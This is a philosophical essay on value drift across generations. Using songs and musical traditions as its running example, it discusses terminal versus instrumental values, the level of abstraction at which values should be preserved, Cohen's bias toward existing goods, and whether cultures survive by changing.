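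The distinction between terminal and instrumental values is clear enough in theory. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky) describes an ideal decision system that keeps them apart, like two types of number that a programming language never converts into each other. In people, the two are harder to tell apart. *Means and Ends* (Gloor, 2015) explains that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two usually go together, and suggests thought experiments to separate them. For example, someone who would mind the loss of a rare rodent species even if it affected nothing else may value biodiversity for its own sake. Her answer is only evidence, though, because she may not have fully imagined the loss having no other effects.

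Peter McCluskey (2023), in *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values*, classes most human values as instrumental. He thinks that selfishness explains many supposedly noble motives, that people pursue wealth, prestige and safety largely because these give them more power to get other things, and that most values depend on context. He even claims that almost all the values humans don't share with other species are instrumental. Sex evolved as a means of spreading genes, but people often want it for its own sake, and he isn't certain whether it is a terminal or an instrumental value for him. Because he thinks people exaggerate how many of their goals are terminal, he tries to be a little more accepting of strange descendants.

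If he is right, much drift may be as harmless as a commuter no longer caring about trains. But losing an instrumental value is harmless only if people no longer need it for the purpose it served. A trading town that stops valuing honesty will soon be poorer, even if nobody there ever valued honesty for its own sake.

The case of sex also points to a weakness in the classification. A value's origin is separate from what the value means to the person who holds it. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped genes to spread, but a father doesn't love his daughter as a means of spreading his genes, and few fathers would stop loving her if they learned that the hospital had mixed up two babies. This doesn't rebut the evidence that people misjudge their own motives, but it does mean that an evolutionary explanation of music or friendship leaves open whether people now value it for itself.

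Not knowing which values are terminal is a poor reason to think that losing them would be harmless. Suppose a society has twenty cherished values, each with only a one in ten chance of being terminal. If those chances are independent, there is about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one is terminal. Descendants who dropped all twenty would then probably have lost something their ancestors valued for its own sake, though nobody could say what. The chances may not be independent, since a general argument like McCluskey's could be right about all twenty at once. But he admits that human terminal values have some complexity, and he isn't sure how to classify his own.

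Parfit's test is useful here because people can often apply it without knowing which of their values are terminal. A woman may be certain that she doesn't want to end up friendless, even if by then she no longer wants friends, but not know whether she values friends for themselves or for the comfort they bring.

People could also try to learn more about their values before letting them change much. A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* thinks this would be worth giving up far more than ten years out of a possible billion. Hanson is sceptical of delay. In Lantz's version of his argument, if people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers without building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. He may be right that people learn what they value partly by trying things, but a change in values may be harder to reverse than a bad computer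 design, because there may be nobody left who wants the old values back.

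## At what level of abstraction should values be preserved?

Someone can be sure she doesn't want music to die out and still not know what would count as preserving it. Her descendants might sing different songs, or make patterned sounds that she wouldn't recognise as singing. She can't say whether they have lost something she values until she decides how generally to describe it.

### Hanson's challenge

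Hanson put this problem to Grace using an example. In Lantz's retelling, it starts with a particular song. Someone who likes the song might accept losing it as long as people still liked its genre, such as hip hop. She might accept losing hip hop as long as people still liked music, and even losing music as long as people enjoyed something like it that was complex, difficult and impressive and left room for skill and expression. Each step describes the valued thing at a higher level of abstraction, so more possible futures would fit the description. Hanson asked where to stop, and said it bothered him that there was no principle for choosing.

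Two people could agree about everything that will happen to music and still disagree about how much will be lost, because they want it preserved at different levels of abstraction. As far as anyone knows, nobody alive can sing a song from ten thousand years ago, so someone who wants a particular song to survive should expect almost every distant future to be a loss. Someone who would be content with something like music may expect hardly any loss.

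Grace replied that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value, and she asked whether Hanson didn't want the things he valued to last. This seems right. She doesn't need a principle that picks the same level for everybody, because she only has to know what she herself cares about. She had already worked this out for food when she said she could lose broccoli but not the enjoyment of eating. But her reply doesn't much help someone who loves a song and can't tell whether they love it as that song, as hip hop or as music.

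Hanson also stops at some level of abstraction, although he finds such judgements very hard. When Mowshowitz asked him what sort of future he would regret, Hanson said he would be disappointed by vast uniformity and hoped for something interesting, with many complex parts interacting. That standard is far more abstract than "something like music", but some futures would still fail to meet it.

### A test with numbers

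We can make the question more precise by looking at all the futures a description covers. "Music survives" covers futures that still have a particular song, futures that have only its genre, and futures with quite different music. If a person rates all of these about equally, she can aim to preserve music and leave the details to her descendants. If she rates some far below others, the description is too broad for her, because it could come true in a way she would hate.

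A description is therefore safe for someone to preserve at if any two futures it covers differ in value, by her own ratings, by no more than a tolerance she has chosen. The two that differ most are the best and the worst, so the condition is:

highest rating covered − lowest rating covered ≤ tolerance

Here are invented ratings for two people, Ruth and Daniel, who love the same song.

| Future | Ruth | Daniel |
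|---|---|---|
| The song survives | 100 | 100 |
| Only the genre survives | 99 | 97 |
| Only music survives | 92 | 70 |
| Only something like music survives | 60 | 65 |
| Nothing of the kind survives | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both choose a tolerance of 10. "Music survives" covers the top three rows. Ruth's ratings there run from 92 to 100, a gap of 8, so preserving music is enough for her. "Something like music survives" also covers the fourth row, which widens her gap to 40. Daniel's gap for music is 30, which exceeds his tolerance, so he has to preserve the genre, where his gap is 3.

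Each of them has a coherent level of abstraction at which to stop, between preserving the song itself and accepting anything at all, and it follows from what each cares about. Hanson is right that no principle sets one level for everyone, but this doesn't make any one person's choice arbitrary.

The tolerance matters as much as the ratings. If both raise it to 35, Daniel can settle for something like music, which he rates at 65. Ruth rates it at 60, so she still needs music itself. That makes her harder to satisfy than Daniel, though he is harder to satisfy when the tolerance is 10. We can't say which of them is more attached to the past without saying how much loss they would put up with.

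It also matters that the test compares any two futures, not just neighbouring ones. Suppose someone divides the decline from the song to nothing into twenty steps of 5 points each. Every step is within a tolerance of 10, so a person who compared each future only with the one before would accept all twenty and end up with nothing. If she compared each future with the best one, she would stop after two steps. Hanson's series of retreats and Aaronson's one per cent per generation can both mislead people in this way.

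Hanson could answer that this only moves the arbitrary choice from the level to the tolerance. That is partly fair, but people often set tolerances by asking how much time and money more precision would take. Suppose that if Ruth and Daniel secure only music, the top three futures are equally likely. The average rating is then 97 for Ruth and 89 for Daniel. If they also secure the genre, only the top two futures are possible, and the averages rise to 99.5 and 98.5. Securing the genre is therefore worth 2.5 points to Ruth and 9.5 to Daniel. If it would take each of them time and money worth 5 points, Daniel should secure it and Ruth should not. They no longer need a tolerance, but they need ratings, probabilities and estimates of the time and money required, and for distant futures all three are guesses.

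### Futures nobody has chosen between

Hanson also doubted that people have such ratings. Economists often infer what someone values from what she chooses. In Lantz's version, Hanson points out that this method gives fairly sharp values only for options close to the ones she actually took. Someone who buys a concert ticket instead of a film ticket reveals something about how much she values each. But nobody has ever had to choose between a world with music and a world with something like music in its place. Hanson said that his past actions didn't help him think about such remote choices, and that he had no strong feelings about them.

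A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, explaining Hanson's position, argued that there is little to object to about some value drift because people don't know their values well enough to apply them to very unfamiliar situations. The premise is probably true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because not knowing how to rate a future is different from rating it highly.

Suppose Ruth is sure of her top three ratings but can only place "something like music" between 30 and 90. Her gap for that description is therefore between 10 and 70. Preserving music is still safe for her, but settling for something like music is safe only if her true rating is at the very top of the range. Her uncertainty gives her a reason to preserve more than she may turn out to need, though that reason weakens as preserving more requires greater sacrifices.

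The objection is more serious if the ratings don't exist. Perhaps there is no fact about how Ruth would rate some remote art until she has lived with it, and perhaps she would come to love it or hate it depending on how she first encountered it. Reflective endorsement wouldn't help then, because careful thought could lead her to different verdicts. The test would still work for songs, genres and music, which she knows, but not for anything beyond them.

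People do seem able to pick a level of abstraction when nobody is pressing them. Another commenter on Grace's post, who thought Hanson made too much of cultural differences, listed what belongs to the core of human experience: a child's happy laughter, music, art, dance, stories, spring sunshine on the skin, and a good meal. Most of these are at a middle level, more general than a particular song or dish but more specific than "aesthetic experience". The list is weak evidence about how the commenter would rate strange futures, but it shows that a middle level can come naturally.

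### One song, several series

Hanson's series goes from the song to its genre to music, but the same song belongs to other series too. If a group of friends sing it together every New Year, it is also one of their traditions, then one of the things friends do together, then part of friendship. If it is a lullaby, it is one of the ways parents comfort children. Preserving only the more general value in one series can lose everything that mattered in another. For example, people could keep music but only listen to it alone, or keep friendship but stop singing.

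When Ruth gave 92 to a future with only music, she probably assumed that people would still sing and dance together. If she pictures a future in which they don't, she might give it 55. "Music survives" would then cover ratings from 55 to 100 and no longer be safe for her, though "music survives and people share it" might be. She may therefore need to preserve a combination of conditions from several series. Two such combinations may even be equally safe, with neither more general than the other.

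In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) concludes from an example of friendship that one human value is not one concept, one plan or one piece of the brain. A person who meets an old friend again may feel a warmth that soon fades, because nothing pulls the two of them back into their old ways of being together. A mind could conceivably regrow the whole friendship from that one feeling, but people rarely do so, except when they fall suddenly in love. A friendship needs habits as well as warmth, and a short general description such as "affection between people" leaves those habits out.

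This argument is about individual minds and applies to cultures only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good for singing, which depends on choirs, teachers, festivals and people who know when to join in. Ruth could try to protect herself by adding a condition for each of these. But every condition rules out more futures, and if she adds enough of them, only a world like the present will meet them all.

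### Music that survives badly

A broad category can also survive only in poor examples. If the only music left on Earth were telephone hold music, music would have survived, but Ruth would hardly give that future 92. If she insisted that good music survive, she would need a standard for good music, and that standard might drift along with the music.

In *The Practice of Value*, the philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) argued that general values depend on specific ones, and that many values exist only because people at some time had practices that sustained them. Excellence in opera, for example, did not exist before opera did. He thought it made little sense to say that Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had always existed unnoticed.

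For Raz, a genre is a particular mix of more general values. Romantic comedies may be optimistic, well plotted and generous about people, but so are some domestic dramas, and the two may differ only in how they combine these qualities. He thought people judge most things by first deciding what kind of thing each one is and then applying the standards of that kind. Byzantine and Gothic churches can both be good, even though features that make a church a good Byzantine one would make it a bad Gothic one. The same goes for holidays, parties, fathers and systems of criminal justice. Some things fall between kinds, such as Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, which is neither quite a novel nor quite a documentary. Raz thought readers should judge it by the standards of both.

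On this account, nobody can preserve music without preserving some kind of music. Raz made the same point about friendship, which people can pursue only through the specific forms it has, even though other forms are possible and some might be radically different. Similarly, people can't talk without using some language, though they can do without any particular one. Ruth doesn't mind which genres survive, but she still needs some of them to thrive.

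Raz thought that a value outlasts the practice that gave rise to it. Greek tragedy and its forms of excellence still exist, he argued, though the practices that sustained them ended long ago, and people can forget such a value and later rediscover it from records. But he thought there was no point in a value that nobody could appreciate. If he was right, what is good about opera would still exist even if our descendants had never heard one, but it would be wasted, like a novel that nobody will ever read. His view doesn't settle whether a new genre could make up for that waste.

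Raz's account only partly deals with the hold music example. A tune that keeps callers calm might be excellent by the standards of its kind. But Raz thought a practice was necessary for this sort of value, not sufficient, and that people can keep up practices that are worthless or evil. To show that a genre is poor, one has to argue about what it offers. Opera, for instance, can make words and music enrich each other, while hold music combines almost nothing. This answer is usable, but it depends on the judgement of whoever is arguing, and our descendants may judge differently.

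Kinds can also change without anybody noticing. Raz described two ways this happens. People may take to a variant of the usual thing until it becomes the new norm. Or they may disagree about what makes, say, a novel good, with nothing in their practice to settle the matter, until one view becomes the generally accepted standard. The early Victorian novel turned into the mid-Victorian novel as the standards for judging novels changed. A family that swore to preserve the novel for a thousand years could therefore break its promise without being able to tell when it had done so.

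His account also raises a problem for Ruth's numbers. He thought that works in different genres are often incommensurate, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. If so, there may be no true answer to whether a future with unfamiliar music deserves 92 or 85. Ruth could still sort futures into those she would accept and those she wouldn't, and call a description safe if it covers only acceptable ones. She could then choose a level of abstraction, but she couldn't measure the size of any loss.

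Raz thought that some values exist without any practice to sustain them, including simple sensual pleasures, the beauty of sunsets, freedom, and the value of people themselves. These look like the steadier core that Grace hoped for. But he thought that sensual pleasure and natural beauty give meaning to a life only when they become part of something cultural, as the pleasure of eating does in a family dinner. In his view, descendants who kept only the pleasures that biology guarantees would have kept little of what gives life meaning.

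### When values become simpler

People also move from one level to another without meaning to. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how someone can come to treat her existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo worries mainly that AI systems might acquire broad and dangerous goals in this way, but his clearest examples are human. A person with separate worries about rivers, forests and whales may become an environmentalist. A child who wants to win games may grow up wanting to achieve something on a large scale. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

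Ngo compares simplifying one's values to progress in physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Physicists want a simple theory that still fits the data, and someone simplifying her values wants simple principles that still preserve the values she started with. Utilitarians, for example, get clear answers in cases where other people have only conflicting intuitions, but they have to accept some conclusions that most people reject.

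Hanson's series can be simplified in the same way. Suppose Daniel decides, on reflection, that he always loved hip hop for its skill and expression. His ratings might go from 100, 97, 70, 65 and 0 to 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0. With the same tolerance of 10, he can now accept the loss of music. The test starts from his current ratings, so it can't show whether he has understood himself better or his values drifted while he was trying to describe them.

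Commenters on Ngo's post disagreed about what happens to the older, more specific values. One argued that broad values are mainly convenient summaries. When someone who loves Bob and Alice has to think about economic policy, she will find it easier to consider what is good for people in general, but she is still doing it for Bob and Alice. If she forgets this and starts to care about people in general for their own sake, the commenter would call it value drift. Ngo replied that broad ideas change how people see the particulars. Before Darwin, people had a vague sense that animals suited their surroundings, and his theory changed what that meant. Similarly, students who acquire strong political beliefs may come to feel differently about friends on the other side.

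Both can happen, but with music, mistaking a summary for the value seems the greater danger. A woman who tells a stranger that she loves a song for its skill and expression is summarizing her love for it. If she then treats the summary as the thing she values, she may agree to a substitute that would not move her. She can partly guard against this by imagining in detail, before she agrees, what it would be like to spend her evenings on the substitute.

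It is also unclear why anyone has to simplify their values. Ngo's reason is that unsystematised values often leave it undefined what to do, or even what counts as a lie. One commenter asked why this needs fixing, since people whose values conflict usually follow whichever feels stronger at the time. Experience can also make judgement more specific. In another commenter's example, chess beginners learn a fixed value for each piece, and experts learn more and more exceptions. Raz took a similar view of values. He contrasted a man who knows the bus timetable perfectly with a woman who is a good judge of which wine to serve. She weighs so many things at once that she could never fully explain how she chooses. Raz thought that people who rely on abstract statements of a value, and deny that they need to understand it in context, fall into "one of the most pernicious forms of fanaticism."

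Ngo also describes the opposite change, which he calls value concretization. Someone may start out caring about friendship in general and end up caring mainly about a few friends. He also thinks people feel a strong urge to systematise their morals but hardly ever their taste in food. If music is more like food, people who love it shouldn't expect to find a principle for deciding how general their love is, and it isn't a fault if they don't.

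### Passing on an abstraction

Even if Ruth would be content with any music, telling her descendants to preserve music may not be a good way to get it. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson argues that people inherit their more abstract goals from their culture and work out the details for themselves. Someone planning a journey looks for the best route, but her culture has taught her what to count as a drawback, which kinds of transport to prefer and which rules not to break. Hanson thinks modern people inherit more abstract goals than people used to. For example, they are less willing to perform a ritual without knowing the reason for it. This makes sense in a fast-changing world, where specific instructions soon go out of date.

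The disadvantage of preserving abstract values is that people copy them less reliably. They often have to infer an abstract value from what others do, and different people infer different things. A girl learning a song can check it note by note. If she tries to work out what good music is from her parents' record collection, she may conclude that good music is old, or sad, or loud.

Hanson notes that such errors can cancel out when many people learn independently from varied examples. The earlier random-walk model, again with invented numbers, can show how much this matters. Suppose each learner's guess about a value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If 10,000 people guess independently, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and after 100 generations the society's value has a spread of about 0.1. If they all learn from the same famous film and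 make the same error, the average is as far off as a single guess, and the spread after 100 generations is 10. Hanson thinks culture often passes through a few central films, songs and historical events, which would put the spread closer to 10.

Specific values have a different weakness, because new circumstances can force people to abandon them even when every generation copies them perfectly. If a ritual has a 5 per cent chance of being abandoned this way in each generation, the chance that anyone still performs it after 50 generations is about 8 per cent. Hanson concedes that drift might have been even worse if people had not turned to more abstract goals, so the title of his post is stronger than his argument. A commenter wanted more examples and wasn't certain that people misunderstand abstractions much more than concrete things.

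Some very specific things do last a long time. In Lantz's retelling, Hanson mentions the locations of cities and the languages people speak, which later generations inherit as settled standards. A town may stay beside a river crossing for centuries after people stop needing to wade across. Abstract ideals are more exposed to argument, and it is probably easier to argue someone out of a belief in beauty than out of liking a song. In *The Rise And Fall of Abstraction*, Hanson writes that explicit reasoning about abstractions tends to undermine the ideals people express in them. He thinks this is why most cultures suppress such reasoning and why Socrates had to die, though one trial is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

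Hanson returned to the middle levels in April 2026, in *Why Focus On Mid-Level Goals?*. He argues that people most easily discuss, teach and enforce goals somewhere in the middle of a hierarchy that runs from broad aims to tiny movements. For example, a traveller who decides to fly has to board the plane, find her row and sit down, and she makes many smaller movements without thinking about them. To complain that someone has broken a norm, people have to be able to say what that person did, which is hard for tiny movements and very broad aims. He mentions a theory that people have a natural level of abstraction for concepts in general, called basic level categories. For example, most people who see a spaniel call it a dog, not a spaniel or a mammal.

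This hierarchy differs from the one in his challenge to Grace, because sitting down is a means to flying, while hip hop is a kind of music, not a means to it. His point about teaching still applies. A father can teach his daughter songs and show her why one is better than another, but he can't teach her music without using any songs. Raz would have expected this, since he thought people put general values into practice through specific ones. Hanson adds that behaviour varies most between cultures at these middle levels, so what is easiest to teach may also be quick to change. Ruth might therefore do best to teach her grandchildren the songs she knows, even though she wouldn't consider it much of a loss if their own grandchildren sang different ones.

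## Is anything lost when one good thing replaces another?

Suppose the songs Ruth teaches her grandchildren eventually die out and other songs replace them. People sing as often as before and enjoy it as much. The new songs are so good that Ruth, if she could hear them, would rate this future as highly as one in which the old songs survived. Many people would still feel that the world had lost something when the last person who knew the old songs died.

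### The case for saying no

On the simplest view, it is a mistake to feel that something is lost when one good thing replaces another equally good one, because the total amount of good in the world stays the same. Classical utilitarians count only well-being towards that total. G. E. Moore also counted things like beauty, but he would have reached the same result. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) compares goodness on Moore's view to mass. If you swap a three-gram object for another three-gram object, you still have three grams. Money works in a similar way. If you pick up a $10 bill that a stranger dropped, and one of your own blows away to that stranger, neither of you has any reason to be sorry.

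There is a strong case for this view. People have limited free time, so almost any music that anyone loves became popular by drawing singers and listeners away from something older. Someone who regretted every such replacement would have to regret the rise of the music she loves.

But the totals match less often than one might think. Singers who spent their lives on the old songs may grieve for them, and their grief belongs in the sum. Historical significance may belong there too. Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who want the best total can treat it as valuable for its own sake. A new song would then have to be better in other ways to match one that forty generations have sung. So some of the disagreement is about what to count. It is harder to say whether there is still a loss once everything has been counted.

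### Cohen's bias towards what exists

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, thought that something is lost when one good thing replaces another. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He called this conservatism, though he remained firmly opposed to the Conservative Party. According to the *Editor's Preface* to his collected papers, he took up the subject after someone proposed that the college accept outside money.

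Cohen distinguished a valuable thing from the value it has. Someone who owns a Tintoretto and cares only about its beauty should happily exchange it for a slightly more beautiful Picasso, even if the exchange destroys the Tintoretto. Cohen thought this would treat the painting as a mere container for beauty. He noticed that a person can sensibly say "I'll value this until something better comes along" but can't sensibly say the same about cherishing it. If a painting is worth cherishing, there is reason to regret its destruction even when a better one replaces it. People who care only about total value can't explain that regret, since they can regret only a failure to replace the painting. Cohen concluded that some bias towards existing valuable things is right, and he used the term "particular value" for what this bias responds to.

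Personal value, by contrast, depends on a thing's relation to someone. Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser that he didn't think was especially good and that nobody else had a reason to keep. A lullaby has personal value for the woman whose mother sang it to her. If it also has particular value, strangers who never heard it have some reason to want it to survive. Cohen added, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given. He found the wish to master and improve everything repugnant.

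The bias isn't absolute. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, puts it as a formula. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x gets for being the particular thing it is. Then people should replace x only if:

y − x > Δ(x)

If a singing tradition is worth 100 and gets 20 points of extra weight because it already exists, people should keep it over an alternative worth 100, or even 115, but give it up for one worth 130. Even then they would have something to regret. Keeping the tradition over the alternative worth 115 means passing up 15 points of value, which is why Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste".

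He did not say how large the extra weight should be, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, illustrates the bias with a person who counts familiar things at 1.2 times their real value, and considers a factor of three indefensible. These numbers are only illustrations, but the size of the weight matters. With a weight of 1.2, our descendants' music would have to be a fifth better than ours before we should welcome the exchange, while a weight of three would require it to be three times as good.

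Nebel accepts that it is wrong to care about a painting only as a container for value, but denies that we should therefore be biased towards existing things. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and value it for that reason, not for its resale value. You lose it but acquire another of her dresses that is just as good. It isn't obvious that you should be sorry. You can value the first dress as more than a mere means without preferring it just because you already had it.

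Some valuable things also seem to give nobody a reason to preserve them. Few people think anyone should preserve a sandcastle for ever, and hardly anyone would keep a pleasant sensation if a slightly better one could replace it.

David O'Brien's "mirrored histories", which Quigley discusses, test whether destruction is bad in itself. In one history, a beautiful object has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the other, the same object comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The past and the future are both infinite, so the object exists for equally long in both histories. Anyone who prefers the second seems to object to the destruction itself. Quigley grants that people may have this intuition but doubts that it is strong enough to explain ordinary conservatism, which Cohen thought every sane person shared to some degree. That seems right, because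 most people wouldn't find it odd for someone to be indifferent between the two histories, though they would find it odd for a man to trade in his wife for a marginally better one.

### Valuing something and wanting it to last

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler bases the bias on what it means to value something. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile and humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Scheffler thinks that in either case many people would lose interest in much of what they do, from cancer research to writing music. If so, they care about more than their own experiences, since neither disaster would shorten their lives.

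Samuel Scheffler concludes that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. It is hard to make sense of a person who values many things but sees no reason to preserve any of them. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he uses this as one reason to care whether humanity survives, since most of what people value would disappear with it. His conclusion also supports Grace's reply to Hanson that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value.

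But the infertility story shows only that people need successors. Ruth might lose heart if nobody would ever sing again, yet not mind if people sang something else. The claim also fits some attitudes better than others. Grace enjoys broccoli without wanting her enjoyment to last, but Scheffler means a deeper attachment that leaves a person open to disappointment and grief.

This attachment explains why people favour what exists. As Nebel presents the argument, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. Ruth can be attached to the songs she knows but not to songs that someone will write in three thousand years.

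Nebel finds this account incomplete. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them be destroyed to make room for things he does value. He suggests that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that people have reason to preserve them when lasting is good for those things. A chalk drawing on the pavement, though, might do best if it lasts as long as the artist intended and then fades. If a singing tradition can do well or badly in this sense, people have reason to keep it going even if they don't value it. But it is far from clear that a tradition can. Most people would say that a choir school's closing was bad for the singers and their audience, but many would doubt that it was also bad for the tradition itself.

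Quigley thinks attachment can explain most of what is lost when one good thing replaces another. People become familiar with the things they live among, and losing those things hurts. He thinks the disposition to form attachments is worth having, because someone who is always ready to replace what they have with something better will never be content. Many people are attached to opera, so those who don't like it still have reason to spare them the loss.

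These accounts give different answers when change happens over a long enough period. If a government bans a singing tradition overnight, it separates thousands of people from something they love. But suppose the tradition fades over ten generations, each of which learns slightly fewer songs and is happy with the ones it knows. Nobody loses a song they were attached to. On Quigley's account there is then little to regret, while on Cohen's there is as much to regret as ever, and the same could be true on Nebel's if traditions have a good of their own. Most drift over thousands of years will presumably be gradual, so only the versions of conservatism that depend on the more disputed claims can object to it.

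### Does it matter which came first?

If two musical traditions are equally good, Cohen's bias favours whichever already exists, and it would have favoured the other if history had gone differently. The bias can therefore seem to give a tradition extra weight because of a historical accident.

A conservative can reply that many good attachments start with accidents. Two people may become friends because a teacher sat them next to each other, and neither should be willing to swap the other for an equally pleasant stranger. People have a well-documented bias toward whatever they already have. This doesn't imply that the older tradition is better, but it isn't enough to refute the conservative either. *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* (Nebel, 2015) argues that preferring existing things can be fully rational when they are valuable. The reply is less convincing for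 traditions that nobody alive is attached to, because friendship is no longer a good comparison.

Bader raises a more awkward difficulty, which is that the extra weight depends on when people judge the exchange. Before an equal exchange, they stand to lose a tradition worth 100 plus 20 and gain one worth only 100. Afterwards, the new tradition has its own extra 20 because it now exists, so the exchange looks even. Apparently, then, they should dread the change but stop minding it as soon as it has happened.

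The order of events can also make a mistake not worth correcting. Suppose the existing tradition is worth 100, two possible replacements are worth 110 and 125, and whichever one people currently have gets an extra weight of 20. People should switch to the one worth 125 but not to the one worth 110. If they wrongly switch to the one worth 110, they should stay with it, because moving to the one worth 125 would gain only 15, less than the extra weight of 20.

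With value drift, the effect can build up. Suppose a tradition declines by 15 points in each of five generations, from 100 to 25. Going back one step would gain only 15 points, less than the 20 needed to justify a change, so a bias meant to protect good things would give each generation reason to keep what it has. Going all the way back would gain 75 points and be well worth it, but by then nobody may remember how.

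Quigley's account deals with this better over short periods. People stay attached to something after it is gone, so those who have just lost it still have reason to bring it back, even if that means giving up its replacement. But the attachment fades, and their great-grandchildren will be attached to something else.

Cohen's bias also covers some things that don't exist yet. According to Bader, what counts is whether a thing will exist whatever people choose to do. If new music is certain to replace today's, the bias favors neither, and on Cohen's view there is nothing to regret. That would remove much of the worry about drift, since hardly anyone expects today's songs to be around in ten thousand years. But people's choices affect which music comes next, and all that is certain is that there will be some. Bader objects that Cohen would then be caring only that some music exists, when his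 whole point was to care about particular things. People also regret losses they knew were certain, such as the deaths of their parents.

Bader suggests that we stop treating the bias as extra value and instead say that existing things have a status people ought to respect. This avoids assigning amounts of value that change, but it gives even less guidance on when a replacement is good enough.

### Attachments to unjust practices

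Anyone who defends a bias towards existing things has to explain why it doesn't favour serfdom, which existed and whose upholders were attached to it. Cohen answers that his bias applies only to valuable things. Nebel argues similarly about the Nazi Party. Things could go well or badly for the party, but it was not worth caring about for its own sake, so no one had reason to preserve it.

This is correct, but it doesn't help people who wrongly think their own practices are valuable. Many practices are also partly good and partly bad. A court orchestra, for example, may play beautifully but depend on money that its patron squeezes out of his tenants.

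Quigley instead admits that people do become attached to unjust arrangements, and that ending such an attachment really harms them. His example is suburban housing. He supposes that people grew attached to it innocently, before it turned out to be bad for the climate and for fairness. Their loss counts for something, but not enough to justify keeping the arrangement. This seems the better reply, because it explains why a reformer might owe people patience and help without having to preserve their old way of life.

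Bader also asks why the bias should apply only to good things. If existing goods get extra weight, perhaps existing evils should count as worse than they are. Suppose a bad practice worth −10 counts as −15 because it exists. People should then replace it with one worth −12. Once that exists, it counts as −17, so they should replace it with one worth −14, and so on. They would see every step as an improvement and end up miserable. Conservatives can avoid this by giving existing evils no extra weight, but they still need to explain why goods and evils should be treated differently.

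### Cultures that stay alive by changing

Unlike a painting, a living culture can't last five centuries without changing much, so anyone applying Cohen's bias to a culture first has to know when it has stopped existing.

In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished a culture's existence from its character. A culture exists as long as there is a community with its own language and institutions in which people can make their lives. Its character is what those people believe and do at a given time. Kymlicka valued cultures because they give people options and help them see why those options matter. Protecting a culture's existence therefore serves freedom, while protecting its character would defeat that purpose by taking options away.

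Kymlicka's example was Quebec. Until about 1960, most French-speaking Quebecers were observant Catholics, and the Church ran many of their schools and hospitals. Over the next decade, known as the Quiet Revolution, the province took over much of this work, congregations shrank, and people began to live in ways their parents would have condemned. The culture's character changed enormously, but Kymlicka argued that its existence was never in doubt, because there was still a French-speaking society whose members were making the choices.

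Simard (1990), in *La culture québécoise*, describes these events differently, as the disintegration of an ethnic and religious French Canada, out of which a new Québécois nation emerged. That sounds more like one thing ending and another beginning. A priest in 1950 who thought of his people as French Catholics, wherever in Canada they lived, might well have agreed. Bogoros (1994), in *Culture and the Abstract Individual*, concludes that Kymlicka's distinction fails under close examination, and Walker (2009), in *Plural Cultures, Contested Territories*, thinks that theories like his rely on an outdated picture of how peoples and cultures fit together.

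The distinction is still useful, but it depends on what one considers essential. Kymlicka treated the French language as part of the structure and the Catholic faith as part of the character. Someone who saw the faith as the point of being French Canadian would have treated the faith as structure and the language as character. This is Hanson's challenge about levels of abstraction, applied to a people.

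Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, doubted that cultures need preserving. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he describes a man of Irish descent in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, learns Spanish, and listens to Verdi sung by a Maori soprano on Japanese equipment. Waldron argues that the man needs cultural materials, but that they don't have to come from a single intact culture. He also objected that people who set out to preserve a culture usually choose a moment in its history that they like and insist that it stay as it was then. Cultures have always borrowed, merged and adapted, so keeping one fixed stops the changes that helped it survive.

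The snapshot objection is good against anyone who would have kept Quebec as it was in 1950, but weaker against Kymlicka, who wanted people to be free to change their culture's character. The man in San Francisco is also a less reassuring example than he first appears, because he can enjoy Verdi only if conservatories somewhere still train people to sing Verdi. If people only sampled traditions without keeping any up, there would soon be fewer to sample.

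Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, argues that neither immigrants nor their hosts can expect to keep their culture as it was, because contact changes both. He holds this view even though he thinks that valuing something includes wanting it to last. He thinks justice requires that immigrants have full access to basic rights and economic opportunities, but does not require special cultural rights. He does not consider the pressure to learn a country's language and live under its laws unjust in itself, though he thinks informal accommodation is essential.

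Scheffler also doubts that culture is a source of authority in its own right. A devout man keeps the Sabbath because he believes God commands it, and would find it strange to keep it because that is his culture's custom. If he lost his faith, telling him to keep observing it for the sake of the culture would miss what the practice had meant to him.

This is consistent with what Scheffler says about valuing. A woman can want her marriage to last without wanting it to stay as it was on the honeymoon. Similarly, someone can want a tradition to last and hope that later generations will do something new with it.

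### Telling change from loss

These arguments suggest some tests, though none of the authors lists them. The most obvious is continuity. A tradition can change a great deal and still have an unbroken line of people who learned it from one another. Palazzolo (2025), in *Ethics and Future Generations*, quotes UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible heritage, which describes such heritage as something that communities constantly recreate. By this standard, novelty does no harm as long as each generation inherits something to rework.

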